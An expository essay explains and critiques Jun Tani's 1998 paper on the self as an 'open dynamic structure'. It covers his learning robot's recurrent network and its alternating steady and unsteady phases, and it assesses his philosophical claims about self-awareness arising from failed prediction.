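# Jun Tani's 1998 dynamical-systems account of the self in robots

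## The question Tani asked and the ideas behind it

*An Interpretation of the "Self" From the Dynamical Systems Perspective* is a 1998 paper by the Japanese roboticist Jun Tani, then a senior researcher at Sony Computer Science Laboratory in Tokyo. It appeared in the Journal of Consciousness Studies, volume 5, issue 5/6, pages 516–542. Tani had a small mobile robot learn to predict the landmarks on its route, and found that the learning alternated between steady and unsteady phases. He argued that a self is an "open dynamic structure", a system that its goal-directed activity stabilises but having a body keeps unsettling. He also concluded that such a system enters unsteady phases spontaneously, and that the self becomes aware during these phases, when prediction and sensation conflict.

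The paper dates from 1998, although the copy that most readers find online has "October 6, 2011" printed under the title. The same page carries the number of a 1998 Sony technical report, and OIST's *Publications* list also gives the year as 1998.

Tani came to the subject from engineering. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he earned a degree in mechanical engineering from Waseda University in 1981 and then worked for nine years as an engineer at Chiyoda Chemical Engineering and Construction. He joined Sony in 1990, moved to its computer science laboratory in 1993 and earned a doctorate from Sophia University in 1995. From 2001 to 2012 he led a laboratory at the Brain Science Institute of RIKEN, Japan's national research institute, and then held a chair at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). Since 2017 he has been a full professor at the Okinawa Institute of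 Science and Technology (OIST).

### Why Tani did not try to build a "conscious robot"

Tani starts from the problem that people who write about consciousness or the self seldom define either term in a way that someone else could check. He takes his diagnosis from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) accuses nearly every author on the subject of a "first-person-plural presumption", which means writing "we" and assuming that writer and reader find the same things when they look inward. In a passage reprinted in *Book Review*, an online essay about the book, Dennett says he distrusts this presumption because the claims people make under it contradict one another. He suggests that people may differ more than they suppose, and that each may join the school of thought that describes his or her own inner life and then wrongly extend the description to everybody.

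An engineer who sets out to build a conscious robot has to decide beforehand what consciousness is and write it into the machine. Tani makes the point most bluntly in a Japanese essay of about 1998, *主体と客体のはざまで揺らぐロボットの自己意識の問題*, whose title means roughly "the problem of self-consciousness in a robot wavering between subject and object". Even if the "consciousness" module runs exactly as its builder intended, that does not justify the name. Tani sees the same fault in the symbols of artificial intelligence and in the models of artificial emotion that were then in fashion, because researchers stipulate the symbols or emotions and then study only how they operate.

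Tani looked for an alternative in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the biologist Francisco Varela with Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. He reads Varela as saying that mind lies in the coupling between a bottom-up process that starts from the world and a top-down process that starts from the subject, and that neither is independent of the other. Tani also cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had argued that people who study only the problems of consciousness will not solve them, but that the problems may disappear once the relations among the other elements of cognition are well understood. If that is right, researchers cannot design a self directly, but they can build the interacting processes and see whether anything resembling a self emerges.

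In what Tani calls the constructivist approach, researchers study minds by building artificial systems and then analysing them. Tani's Japanese essay describes three stages. First, the researcher builds a system whose parts (learning, recognition, attention, action) interfere with one another. Second, the researcher runs an experiment, which must lead to a discovery; Tani considers it meaningless if it merely confirms what the builder had in mind. Third, the researcher interprets the result by comparing the mathematical pattern with what physiologists, psychologists and philosophers have written about human experience. Without this interpretation, Tani thinks, the researcher has only shown how a physical system develops from its starting conditions.

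Tani uses the robot's "subjective mind" only as a metaphor for a process that interprets incoming signals using what the robot has stored from earlier experience. He writes that constructivist descriptions of the self "can never be more than metaphorical", though comparison with human experience may strengthen the metaphor. The method avoids one kind of circularity because Tani put no component called "self" into the machine, but it is less clear that it escapes Dennett's criticism. The accounts of experience that Tani uses for comparison, such as Heidegger's carpenter with a hammer, are statements about what "we" notice and when, so the presumption he kept out of the robot's design returns when he interprets the robot.

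### Two schools of robotics

Coupling top-down and bottom-up processes also mattered in practice, because roboticists had spent decades favouring one or the other. In the late 1940s Grey Walter built a "turtle" with light sensors and a very simple controller, which avoided obstacles and approached lights along surprisingly complicated paths. Symbolic AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s worked top-down. They saw the logical manipulation of symbols as the essence of intelligence, and gave robots such as the Stanford Cart and Shakey, built at the research institute SRI, internal models of the world to plan with. Tani grants that this work enriched the theory of AI. But the robots coped badly whenever the model differed from the actual room, and they could not plan in real time.

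Rodney Brooks reacted against all this at the end of the 1980s with behaviour-based robotics. His robots mapped sensor readings more or less directly onto motor actions, as reflexes do, and any order in their behaviour came from the continual interaction between robot and surroundings. Tani admired the result, but in an earlier Japanese paper, *認知と自律性の問題について* ("On the problem of cognition and autonomy", 1996), he admits he is reluctant to call a robot "cognitive" if it holds no description of the world in any form. For him, the problem of cognition begins when a robot tries to acquire such a description and use it to predict and plan.

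Tani's 1998 claim that behaviour-based robotics involved a "strong negation" of representation is somewhat unfair to Brooks. The historical survey *Intelligence without Representation*, which borrows its title from Brooks's best-known paper, quotes his later protest that he had rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but had left room for "partial models of the world". A narrower criticism still holds, which is that a robot that runs on reflexes has no expectations for the world to contradict. Tani suspected that the self would be found in that contradiction.

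### The robot that halts

An obvious compromise is to combine the two schools in layers. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had proposed hybrid systems in which a lower level handles raw signals by pattern-matching, an upper level handles symbols, and a categoriser translates between them. Tani's main argument against the hybrid is an example from robot navigation.

A robot with range sensors drives around an office. The categoriser sorts the stream of readings into a few landmark types, such as straight corridor, corner, branch and room entrance. The upper level records the order of the landmarks and builds a map as a finite state machine, which is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. Suppose a branch follows the corner and a room entrance follows the branch. At the corner, the robot can predict a branch. If the categoriser then detects one, the machine moves to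 its next state and predicts a room entrance.

Suppose the categoriser reports a room entrance instead. The machine has no rule for one at this point, so it stops, and the robot is lost.

Tani considers three of the repairs available to engineers. The first is to improve the categoriser so that it makes fewer mistakes, which he thinks only postpones the problem. The second is an exception-handling routine that changes the map whenever something unexpected turns up. But the mismatch may be a single noisy reading, in which case the robot should leave the map alone, or someone may have rebuilt the corridor, in which case it should change the map permanently. Either cause could produce the same reading, and Tani argues that no logical rule inside the system can distinguish them. The third repair is statistical. In a footnote in *Symbols and Dynamics in Embodied Cognition*, Tani (2003) concedes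 that an extra algorithm could estimate the robot's most likely position, but says it could create its own symbol grounding problem.

The name "symbol grounding problem" comes from Harnad, who asked how the symbols in a machine could mean anything to the machine itself. Tani uses the term in a more operational sense, for cases where a gap opens between a symbol and what it stands for, and the system cannot close that gap through its own operations.

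The example works against a machine that holds exactly one current state and a rigid list of rules, but it is weaker against the statistical repair. A map that assigns a probability to every possible position shifts its probabilities at a surprising landmark instead of halting. Tani asserts in a footnote that this approach has a difficulty too, but he doesn't demonstrate it. Systems that don't use symbols also have to distinguish noise from lasting change. Tani lists this among the problems of his 1998 robot, which cannot judge whether to trust a new experience or an old memory. He wants a better system to keep running while the question stays open, with its two levels continuing to adjust to each other. He says these adjustments are meant to postpone the inconsistency, and he does not promise that they will resolve it completely.

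### Attractors and chaos

To build such a system, Tani used dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time according to a rule. A system's state is the set of numbers that describes it at one moment. Its phase space is the set of all its possible states, and its trajectory is the path it takes through that space. In many systems, trajectories end up in the same restricted pattern of states wherever they start. Mathematicians call this pattern an attractor.

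The simplest attractor is a fixed point, where the system comes to rest. A limit cycle is a closed loop that the system repeats forever. In quasi-periodic motion, two or more rhythms combine but never exactly realign, so the pattern stays orderly without exactly repeating. A chaotic attractor also never repeats, and any small difference in the starting state soon becomes a large one. Tani describes chaotic behaviour as random and nondeterministic, and it looks that way from outside, but the rule that generates it may involve no chance.

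The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, puts a number on these differences. Start two copies of a system a tiny distance d apart. After n steps the distance between them is, on average, about d × e^(λn) for as long as it stays small. Tani states the resulting test in a footnote: a positive exponent indicates chaos, zero indicates quasi-periodic motion, and a negative exponent indicates a limit cycle or a fixed point. (This holds for systems that move in discrete steps, as his network does. In a system that moves continuously, the largest exponent of a limit cycle is zero.)

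Tani compares his network with a standard textbook case, the logistic map, in which each value x between 0 and 1 yields the next through the rule

x(next) = r · x · (1 − x),

where r is a constant. With r = 2.8 the values settle at about 0.643, and λ is about −0.22: two nearby starting values draw together by a fifth at each step. With r = 3.2 they alternate between about 0.513 and 0.799, a limit cycle of period two. With r = 4 they are chaotic and λ is about 0.69, so that a small gap roughly doubles at each step and a difference of one millionth grows to the size of the whole range in some twenty steps. The formula is the same throughout. Only r has changed, and a change of this kind in the type of attractor is a bifurcation.

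### A network in place of the map

The recurrent neural network, or RNN, gave Tani a dynamical system that could learn. An ordinary feedforward network turns an input into an output and keeps nothing. An RNN also has context units, whose activity it copies back into itself at the next step:

(prediction, new context) = F(input, old context).

The function F depends on the network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections. Training adjusts them to improve the predictions. The context serves as memory. A robot needs memory because two corners of a room may look identical to its sensors, and it can then tell them apart only by the route it took.

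If the network takes each prediction as its next input, it runs without any signal from the world. It is then a dynamical system of the same general kind as the logistic map, with thousands of weights in place of r. As learning changes the weights, the system's attractor may change from a fixed point to a cycle or to chaos. Jeffrey Elman and Jordan Pollack had already trained RNNs on example sentences and found that the networks picked up grammatical structure. The regularities lay in the attractor dynamics, with no visible list of rules. This appealed to Tani because it removed the homunculus, the little reader inside the head who looks at symbols and moves them about.

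Tani's second reason concerns a shared metric space, one in which distances can be measured. There is no distance between the symbols "branch" and "room entrance", and a categoriser can link them to the sensor readings only by an arbitrary convention. If prediction and perception are both patterns of real numbers, a disagreement between them has a size, and a slight disagreement can push each slightly towards the other without stopping the process. *Objectifying the Subjective Self* (Tani, 2008) makes the same argument. The 1998 robot only partly fits it. A competition among units selects a single landmark category before the RNN receives anything, so the network's input is rather close to a symbol. The graded values are in the network's predictions and in how strongly those predictions act on perception.

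The best evidence for Tani's optimism came from an earlier robot, Yamabico, which had a laser range finder. Whenever a new path opened, Yamabico either took it or stayed on course, and an RNN learned to predict the next range image from the current image and the choice. About half an hour of exploration supplied 193 training steps. Tani then started the robot from arbitrary places with the RNN's context units set at random. The predictions were wrong at first but became accurate within ten steps in every trial, because the sequence of sensor readings drew the context units back into their usual pattern. The predictions also recovered after heavy noise made the robot lose its place, as long as it kept moving.

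Tani looked for the cause in the network's phase space. He ran the network on its own for 2,000 steps with random branch choices, and the state always ended up on the same set of short line segments, whatever its starting point. Each segment corresponded to one branching point in the room, where the robot could go two ways. An outside observer could read the set as a finite state machine. Unlike the machine in the office example, the set was an attractor, so the state would return to it after noise pushed it away. Tani did not compare this recovery with that of a probabilistic map. He had also programmed the detection of branches by hand, so he still did part of the categoriser's work himself.

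Yamabico also learned only once, from a fixed set of data, in an unchanging room. In 1996 Tani considered this a serious shortcoming, because training the network on new cases badly disrupted what it had already learned. He wrote that an agent with finite experience in an open world will always meet contradictions and must keep operating when it does. For the 1998 experiment he therefore built a robot that kept learning between journeys.

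## The robot, its networks and what the experiment found

The 1998 robot was a small wheeled machine with a video camera on top and touch sensors around its body. It drove clockwise around a walled space, keeping the outer wall on its left, and encountered five landmarks on each circuit: three corners in the wall and two objects with coloured patterns. It had to learn the order and spacing of the landmarks well enough to predict the next one before reaching it. Tani, Yamamoto and Nishi (1997), in *Dynamical Interactions between Learning, Visual Attention, and Behavior*, describe an earlier version of the experiment and give several details that Tani's 1998 paper leaves out.

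### One camera, two jobs

The camera's field of view was 60 degrees wide and 40 degrees high, so the robot could not see the wall on its left and an object on its right at the same time. To follow the wall, the robot turned its camera fully left, found the edge where the wall met the floor and traced it round to the front, which took about two seconds. The movements of the camera head recorded the shape of the edge, and a hand-coded function turned that shape into commands for the wheels. To look for objects, the robot swept its camera from the front to the right until it found a patch of colour. The walls and floor were white and grey, so the robot could pick out an object by colour alone.

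The robot could not steer while it searched for an object or tried to recognise one, so it risked hitting the wall if it looked for too long. But its recognition network needed time to settle, and it might misidentify an object after too brief a look. In the 1997 version, a small extra network predicted how the wall edge would change while the camera pointed elsewhere, but its accuracy dropped within a few seconds.

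### From an image to a prediction

When the robot reaches a coloured object, the camera centres the coloured patch, and the software shrinks it to 10 × 10 pixels and assigns each pixel to one of three colour categories. This image goes to a Hopfield network of 300 units (10 × 10 × 3), which stores patterns as fixed points. When the network receives an incomplete or noisy version of a stored pattern, its activity moves step by step towards the stored one. On the robot, this took up to several seconds.

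Two-way connections link the Hopfield network to a row of winner-take-all units, each representing a category. These units inhibit one another until only one stays active, and that unit's category is the robot's answer to "what". A second group of winner-take-all units represents "where" using the rotation of the left and right wheels since the previous landmark, so "where" means movement since that landmark rather than a position on a map. After each recognition, the connections between units that were active together grow stronger, so the robot's categories also change with experience.

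The association network then assigns a single unit to each new combination of "what" and "where". The active unit provides the input to the RNN, which has 9 input units, 9 output units, 25 context units and 25 hidden units (units that lie between input and output). At each landmark, one input unit is 1 and the rest are 0. The outputs take values between 0 and 1, and a high value means high confidence that the corresponding combination will come next. These values then pass back through the association network to the "what" and "where" units, so the top-down prediction is ready when the next landmark comes into view.

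Tani named the "what" and "where" modules TE and PE, after areas of the human brain, and likened the RNN to the prefrontal cortex. He says he used the physiological findings only abstractly.

### Balancing prediction against perception

A correct prediction helps the recognition network settle faster, but a wrong one can override the image and cause what Tani calls "illusions". He therefore gave the robot a running measure of how accurate its predictions had been.

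The measure is a dot product, the sum of each predicted value multiplied by the corresponding actual value. The actual value is 1 for the winning category and 0 for all the others, so the dot product equals the value the robot had predicted for whatever it then perceived. Predictability is the sum of the dot products for "what" and "where", and the error in Tani's graphs is 1 minus the normalised predictability. For instance, if the robot had given 0.8 to the right "what" and 0.6 to the right "where", the sum would be 1.4 out of a possible 2, or 0.7 after normalisation, and the error would be 0.3.

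Predictability affects the robot's behaviour through three rules:

1. Above a threshold, the camera turns right in time for an object that the RNN predicts. Below a threshold, the camera disregards the prediction and alternates between following the wall and searching for objects.
2. The strength of the top-down signal to the winner-take-all units rises in proportion to predictability.
3. The maximum time for the Hopfield network to settle falls as predictability rises.

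For the 1997 version, Tani and colleagues write the second and third rules as equations, with the error averaged over the last five predictions:

strength = a × (1 − error)

maximum number of updates = b + c × error

Here a, b and c are constants. The strength multiplies the RNN's prediction, and each winner-take-all unit adds the result to the signals it receives from the other winner-take-all units and from the Hopfield network.

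An invented example shows the effect. Let a = 1, b = 10 and c = 50. A blurred image gives object 1 a support of 0.6 and object 2 a support of 0.4, while the RNN's predictions for them are 0.1 and 0.8. The robot settles on a winner through many small updates, but a single sum shows the principle.

| | Average error 0.1 | Average error 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of top-down signal | 0.9 | 0.2 |
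| Maximum number of updates | 15 | 50 |
| Total for object 1 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.69 | 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62 |
| Total for object 2 | 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12 | 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Robot recognises | object 2 | object 1 |

The same image leads to different answers depending on how accurate the robot's recent predictions were. Tani describes this self-measurement as a type of "awareness" that the architecture would otherwise lack. So although he built no "self" into the robot, he did include a component that monitors the robot's own state.

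### Learning during "sleep"

After every 15 landmarks, or about three circuits, the robot stopped and "slept". Tani introduced this stage to protect the RNN's old memories while it learned new ones. He thought it biologically implausible to save every past journey and retrain the network on all of them, so he drew on a theory from neuroscience that the hippocampus holds recent episodes for a while and passes them to the cortex during sleep.

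The robot keeps the sequence of landmarks from its latest journey in a temporary store. The RNN then runs on its own predictions to generate a sequence from what it has already learned, as a kind of rehearsal. Training continues from the existing weights for 6,000 steps on the new and rehearsed sequences together. The 1997 version mixed 14 recorded landmarks with 14 rehearsed ones. Training stops when the robot sets off again and resumes at the next sleep.

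Rehearsal can preserve only what the network currently generates. A network that has settled into a regular cycle rehearses that cycle, but one whose activity has become irregular rehearses an irregular sequence, which then goes into the next round of training.

### Three trials in an unchanged room

Tani ran three separate trials in the same room. Each trial had seven journeys, each followed by a sleep, and covered 105 landmarks in total, or about 21 circuits.

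To find out what the RNN had learned, Tani froze its weights at a chosen moment and ran it on its own for 6,000 steps, as he had done with Yamabico's network. He plotted the average activity of half the context units against that of the other half. If the plot shows just five points, the network is in a cycle of period 5, which matches the five landmarks in the room.

The weights were random at first, so the error began high in every trial. All three networks settled to a fixed point during the first learning period and then diverged.

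| Trial | Second learning period | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cycle of period 5 | Weak chaos in the 5th period (λ = 0.0011), cycle of period 5 in the 6th |
| 2 | Cycle of period 2 | Quasi-periodic in the 4th period, cycle of period 5 in the 5th, chaos in the 7th (λ = 0.14) |
| 3 | Cycle of period 5 | Error almost eliminated after the first learning period |

When the Lyapunov exponent is 0.14, a small difference between two copies of the network doubles in about five steps, or one circuit of the room. Doubling takes about 630 steps when the exponent is 0.0011, and the difference would grow by only 12 per cent over the 105 landmarks of a whole trial. An exponent that small is hard to distinguish from zero, which would indicate quasi-periodic motion, and Tani gives no margin of error.

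Both exponents describe the RNN running alone with frozen weights. Tani did not measure chaos in the robot's movement, and a journey of 15 landmarks would be far too short to do so. The result still matters for the robot, because the RNN also runs on its own predictions when it rehearses.

The best evidence of the robot's actual behaviour is a comparison of two successive journeys in trial 1. From step 75 to step 89, which Tani chose to represent the steady phase, the predictions were highly accurate and the perceived landmarks repeated every five steps. From step 60 to step 74, his example of the unsteady phase, some predictions failed and the landmarks did not repeat every five steps, although the room was the same. A camera above the workspace recorded the robot's path, which wound more in the unsteady phase, especially near objects and corners. The robot misdetected landmarks when it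 meandered badly. Tani infers that the higher prediction error had made the robot look at objects for longer, which left it less time to steer.

The evidence for spontaneous switching comes mainly from trials 1 and 2. Tani names these two when he describes attractors that vary from time to time, and he identifies trial 3 as the exception, where the error was minimised. Tani (2009), in *Autonomy of 'Self' at Criticality*, reviews the same three trials but omits the exception, writing only that learning did not completely minimise the errors.

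### The added corner

At step 105 of trial 3, Tani added one sharp corner to the room and let the robot continue to step 225. The prediction error soon rose and remained high until about step 165, while the RNN's attractors were chaotic, with positive Lyapunov exponents. The error fell after the trial's 11th learning period, and a cycle of period 6, matching the six landmarks, appeared after the 14th. The robot therefore needed four journeys in the altered room before its predictions improved, and seven before the network settled into the new cycle.

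The robot took a long time to learn about one corner, partly because of the arbitration rule. The average predictability was still high just after the change, so the old memory of five landmarks produced strong top-down signals when they were wrong. With a five-prediction average like the one in the 1997 version, a complete failure after four perfect predictions raises the error only to 0.2, and the top-down signal keeps 80 per cent of its full strength. The resulting mistakes also disturbed the lower networks. Tani found that the RNN's outputs no longer corresponded to the same images as before, which added to the confusion.

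Tani and colleagues had seen a milder effect in 1997, when they altered part of an earlier workspace. The error rose as the robot approached the altered part and fell again elsewhere, and the rises faded as learning continued. They inferred that some of the old memory had survived, but said they would need more experiments to tell whether this was general. A single run of each kind cannot show why the 1998 robot had more trouble.

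### Why coherence broke down in an unchanged room

The added corner explains the unsteady phase that followed it, but nobody changed the room in trials 1 and 2. Tani attributes the breakdowns in those trials to a loop between the networks and the robot's body. When predictability falls, the robot looks at objects longer and drifts off course, and from its new position it misses landmarks or mistakes one for another. A missed landmark can also alter the "where" category of the next one, because the robot measures its movement from the last landmark it detected. The faulty sequence enters the temporary store, and the RNN learns it during the next sleep. On the following journey, the predictions, looking times and path all change again.

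The 1997 robot had already shown part of this loop. On one early circuit it misdetected a corner right after recognising the second object, and its predictions took a while to recover. Tani and colleagues suspected that even the smooth regime was "only marginally stable", because they had seen it collapse after a long stable period.

Learning adds a second source of instability, since the same record can support several rules. In Tani's example, a robot perceives the sequence "a b c a d c a b c". The RNN could learn the repeating pattern "a b c" and treat the "d" as a mistake, or it could learn all nine letters as one long cycle. It could also learn that "a" leads sometimes to "b" and sometimes to "d". A chaotic RNN can imitate this randomness, because tiny differences in its context units determine which letter comes next. The nine letters don't show which rule is right, so Tani considers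 the choice somewhat arbitrary. After each sleep, the robot may treat its world as regular or as unpredictable.

This example makes the chaos harder to interpret. A chaotic RNN may be a reasonable model of a sequence in which landmarks are sometimes missing. In that case, the network has learned something true about the robot's unreliable perception, and its chaos need not mean that prediction and perception conflict at that moment.

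Tani's earlier robot Yamabico learned only once, and its predictions always recovered. This is consistent with the idea that continual learning makes the system unstable. But Yamabico also had a different sensor and control program from the 1998 robot, so comparing the two cannot establish that continual learning caused the instability.

### Growing precision and the sand pile

In 2009 Tani revisited why the steady phase does not last and argued that success makes the robot brittle. As the error falls, the robot has less time to look at each landmark, so the camera must turn towards it at exactly the right moment. The robot also repeats almost the same path and learns the same sequence again and again, which leaves it with a narrow, fixed image of each landmark. Eventually a little noise is enough to make recognition fail, and the loop described in 1998 can turn that one failure into an unsteady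 phase. On this account the arbitration rule causes trouble in both phases, because it makes the robot drift when errors are high and leaves it no margin for mistakes when they are low.

Tani compares this process to a sand pile that the physicist Per Bak and two colleagues simulated in 1987. They dropped grains onto the pile one at a time, and its sides grew steeper until it reached a critical state, in which a single grain could set off an avalanche. Nobody could predict when avalanches would come, but their sizes followed a power law, with the frequency of avalanches of size s proportional to s^(−k) for some constant k. Bak called this self-organised criticality, because the pile reaches the critical state through its own growth. In the analogy, the robot's increasing precision corresponds to the steepening sides.

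As evidence of self-organised criticality, Tani counted the steps between successive error peaks above 0.5 in the three trials. He plotted the distribution on logarithmic axes, where a power law forms a straight line, and reported a long tail with a "near power-law profile". He said confirming self-organised criticality might require a larger dataset.

Tani was right to be cautious, because a trial of 105 landmarks cannot contain an interval longer than 105 steps. The data therefore span at most about two orders of magnitude, which by a common rule of thumb is the minimum for claiming a power law. He reports no statistical test against other long-tailed distributions. He also doesn't mention excluding the start of each trial, when the untrained network made large errors in quick succession and would have produced many short intervals. In addition, he measured the time between breakdowns,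 whereas the sand-pile result concerns the size of avalanches. The data better support his more modest finding that the breakdowns had no dominant rhythm, although purely random failures would have none either.

### The missing comparison runs

All these results come from three trials with one robot, in one room and one altered version of it. Hand-coded programs controlled the steering and aimed the camera, so some of the drift may be due to how those programs handled long looks at objects. Tani reports no run with the arbitration rule switched off, which would hold the looking time and the strength of the top-down signal constant. If the phases still alternated in such a run, changes in looking time could not be the main cause; if they stopped, the alternation would seem to be a product of one particular control rule. It would also be useful to stop all learning once the robot had reached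 a steady phase and see whether the phase lasted.

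## From failed prediction to self-awareness: the argument and its critics

In Tani's experiment, the robot's predictions worked for a while and then failed, partly because of its own movements and learning. Tani calls a system that behaves this way an open dynamic structure. He then identifies the self with this structure, and self-awareness with the periods when its predictions fail.

### The open dynamic structure

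Signals from the "objective world" interact with the predictions of the "subjective mind" to produce a recognition and an action. The action changes what the robot will sense next. The robot also learns from the recognition, which changes how it will interpret the next signal. Tani calls the structure open because the relation between the two sides never stops changing.

In Tani's account, the system tends toward both goal-directedness and instability. He uses "goal-directed" very broadly, to include learning, perceiving and steering, because each is aimed at removing whatever inconsistency the system currently faces. The instability comes from having a body. Motors and networks need time to work and memory is limited, so every correction has side effects, such as the drift that followed the robot's longer looks at objects, and these create new inconsistencies.

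Tani draws support from the biophysicist Koichiro Matsuno, who wrote of an "internal observer" whose observations alter its relation to the thing observed, because both are part of the same loop. This observer can't step outside the loop to find the single best solution, so it can only keep adjusting.

With both tendencies at work, Tani expects the system neither to settle permanently nor to become completely unstable. He thinks it will probably show "chaotic itinerancy", in which a system stays near one almost stable pattern for a while, then wanders to another. Ichiro Tsuda had found this behaviour in a simulated neural network, but Tsuda's equations contain an explicit term that keeps the network out of equilibrium. Tani stresses that his robot has no such term. This supports his case, although three short trials are too few to establish itinerancy.

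He also draws a parallel with Walter Freeman's recordings from the olfactory systems of animals. Freeman found that the activity pattern for a given smell shifted as the animal went on learning, much as the robot's RNN outputs came to correspond to different images after Tani added a corner. Freeman also found chaotic activity when a conditioned animal met an unfamiliar smell. This is a weaker match, because he recorded the chaos while the animal was smelling something, whereas Tani measured it in a network that he had cut off from the world and frozen.

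### The argument step by step

Tani's reasoning about self-consciousness, a word he usually puts in quotation marks, runs as follows:

1. In the steady phase, predictions agree with perceptions and everything proceeds automatically, so nothing separates the subjective mind from the objective world.
2. In the unsteady phase, a gap opens between what the robot expects and what it perceives, and the system's attention turns to this conflict.
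3. People become conscious of themselves when a gap of this kind opens.
4. Therefore the robot's "self-consciousness" arises in the unsteady phase and largely disappears in the steady phase.

The first two steps are about a robot and the third is about people, so the conclusion needs a further premise to connect them. The premise could be that any system with this pattern also has whatever accompanies the pattern in people. The conclusion would then be a substantial discovery, but Tani offers no evidence for this premise, and it is what a sceptic would deny. Alternatively, the premise could be that "self-consciousness" is simply a name for the pattern. The conclusion then follows easily, but it leaves open whether the robot is aware of anything. Tani never explicitly chooses between the two premises, though his remarks about metaphor suggest the second.

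### The carpenter, the patient and the pearls

For the third step, Tani relies on two phenomenologists, philosophers who study experience as it appears to the person having it. In Martin Heidegger's example, a carpenter and his hammer function as a unit while the hammering goes well. When something goes wrong, Tani writes, the two stand out as separate things, and the carpenter becomes conscious of the world as a problem and, at the same time, of himself. Maurice Merleau-Ponty similarly observed that people pay little attention to their bodies until they become ill.

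Illness is a better example for Tani's purpose than the hammer. Heidegger's discussion in *Being and Time* is chiefly about the tool and the interrupted job, and a carpenter whose hammer has come loose will normally look at the hammer. Similarly, the robot spends longer examining coloured objects in the unsteady phase, and its camera never turns to anything one could call the robot itself.

The third step also doesn't fit some everyday cases. A sudden bang is a large prediction error, yet it usually draws attention to the source of the noise. A person remembering a childhood holiday may be highly self-conscious although nothing has gone wrong. Failed prediction may be one common route to self-awareness in people, but these examples give reason to doubt that it is the only route or that it always leads there.

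If self-awareness arises only in unsteady phases, it must come and go. Tani connects this with the philosopher Galen Strawson's 1997 proposal that what we call the self is a succession of many short-lived selves. Strawson compared them to "pearls on a string", and *The Necklace View of the Self* (2019) quotes him describing each one as "a fully distinct existence".

Jeremy Hayward, writing in the same volume of the journal as Tani, accepted the gaps but asked what holds the pearls together so that they seem to belong to one string. His answer in *A rDzogs-chen buddhist interpretation of the sense of self* (1998) draws on Tibetan Buddhist meditation. He argues that a momentary self is a process rather than a thing, and that it arises in stages from a background of "non-dual intelligence and energy". In his account, it has a particle-like aspect, because it seems distinct and located, and a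 field-like aspect, because it also extends beyond any one place.

Tani speculates that the field is the dynamical system and the particles are its episodes of self-consciousness. This gives Hayward's question a concrete answer. The robot's episodes belong together because they share one body and one set of weights, and each episode changes the weights that produce the next.

Hayward's field, however, is a poor fit for Tani's robot because it is already a form of intelligence, while Tani's is a set of connections and motors. Strawson's pearls are a poor fit too. According to *Selves*, a review of Strawson's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the selves he describes are subjects of experience that exist only as long as the experience does. By that definition, a robot without experience has no pearls, however often its predictions fail. Hayward's and Strawson's ideas can help Tani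 describe self-awareness that comes and goes, but they cannot show that the robot has any.

### Four claims about the self

Tani closes the argument with four claims:

1. The system contains an essential structure of the self, and episodes of self-consciousness are this structure unfolding in time.
2. This structure is the open dynamic structure, which goal-directed activity stabilises and embodiment destabilises.
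3. As the relation between subjective mind and objective world keeps changing, the system follows a trajectory that does not repeat, and the uniqueness of this trajectory represents the self.
4. The self becomes aware discontinuously, when incoherence arises unpredictably between the subjective mind and the objective world.

For Tani, the structure of the self is present throughout, even when the robot is circling the room smoothly, and self-awareness is an event that happens within that structure from time to time. A robot driving smoothly therefore has the structure of a self without being aware of it, much as Heidegger's carpenter remains a person while absorbed in hammering. Readers who run the second and fourth claims together may wrongly conclude that Tani thinks the self exists only when predictions fail, which would be close to Strawson's view.

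The third claim rests on a contrast between cognitive systems and machines. Tani writes that a machine behaves as its designer intended and repeats the same trajectory whenever it receives the same inputs, so an outsider can observe and control it completely. A cognitive system appears to determine some of its own activity. This apparent autonomy tempts people to speak of its "self", and Tani traces it to the open dynamic structure. He says that no self would be visible if the system's trajectory settled permanently into a stable pattern.

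### Does an unrepeated trajectory make a self?

A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically after a strong push. In practice it never follows the same path twice, yet nobody credits it with a self. Tani could reply that the pendulum has no goals and makes no predictions, so it does not satisfy the second claim. That is a fair reply, but his account then depends on prediction and goal-directedness, and uniqueness adds very little.

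By Tani's contrast between machines and cognitive systems, the robot seems to count as a machine. The only randomness that Tani mentions in the networks is in their starting weights. If somebody restored those weights and supplied exactly the same camera images and wheel readings, the software should produce the same outputs. This holds even if the networks are chaotic, since a chaotic rule also gives identical results from identical starting points. The robot's path is unrepeatable because nobody can reproduce every bump and flicker of light in the room, but a washing machine's vibrations are also unrepeatable if measured finely enough. So repeatability, at least as Tani defines it, cannot distinguish a cognitive system from a machine.

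Trial 3 raises a different problem. The prediction error nearly vanished, so did that robot have less of a self than the robots in trials 1 and 2?

On the second claim, the robot still had a self during the smooth circuits, because its body and networks had the same design and it only had fewer occasions for self-awareness, whereas on the third it had apparently lost its self because its path had become regular. Tani can reply that the trajectory had not settled "for good", as the added corner showed. But then whether the robot had a self during those circuits depends on what happened later, and perhaps on an experimenter's decision to move a wall. It would be simpler to drop the third claim and keep the second.

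Even the second claim needs some qualification. According to the abstract of the 1998 paper, the open dynamic structure causes spontaneous transitions to the unsteady phase. But the structure was present in trial 3, and the robot passed most of 105 landmarks without such a transition, so the structure at most makes transitions likely.

### Is a large prediction error enough?

Engineers have built devices that register their own prediction errors since long before Tani's robot. A radar system, for example, can follow an aircraft with a tracking filter, a short program that predicts the next position and then corrects itself:

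new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The gain K, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the filter gives the measurement. If the filter predicts a distance of 100 km and the radar measures 104 km, K = 0.25 gives a new estimate of 101 km. If the errors stay large, an adaptive filter can raise K to 0.75, and the same measurement then gives 103 km. This shifts weight from the prediction to the sensors, as the arbitration rule does in the robot when its predictions fail, but few people would say that the filter has become aware of itself.

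Tani's best answer is that a filter has no body and does not change the aircraft's path by tracking it. A ship's autopilot is more like his robot. It can predict how the ship will respond to the rudder, steer accordingly, and revise its model of the ship when the prediction is wrong. Its steering affects what it measures next, and delays in the rudder may make it overcorrect. By Tani's criteria, it seems to have at least a modest open dynamic structure. He must therefore either grant the autopilot a modest self or name something that the robot has and the autopilot lacks. Some philosophers would accept the first option, but it makes the claim about the robot much less striking.

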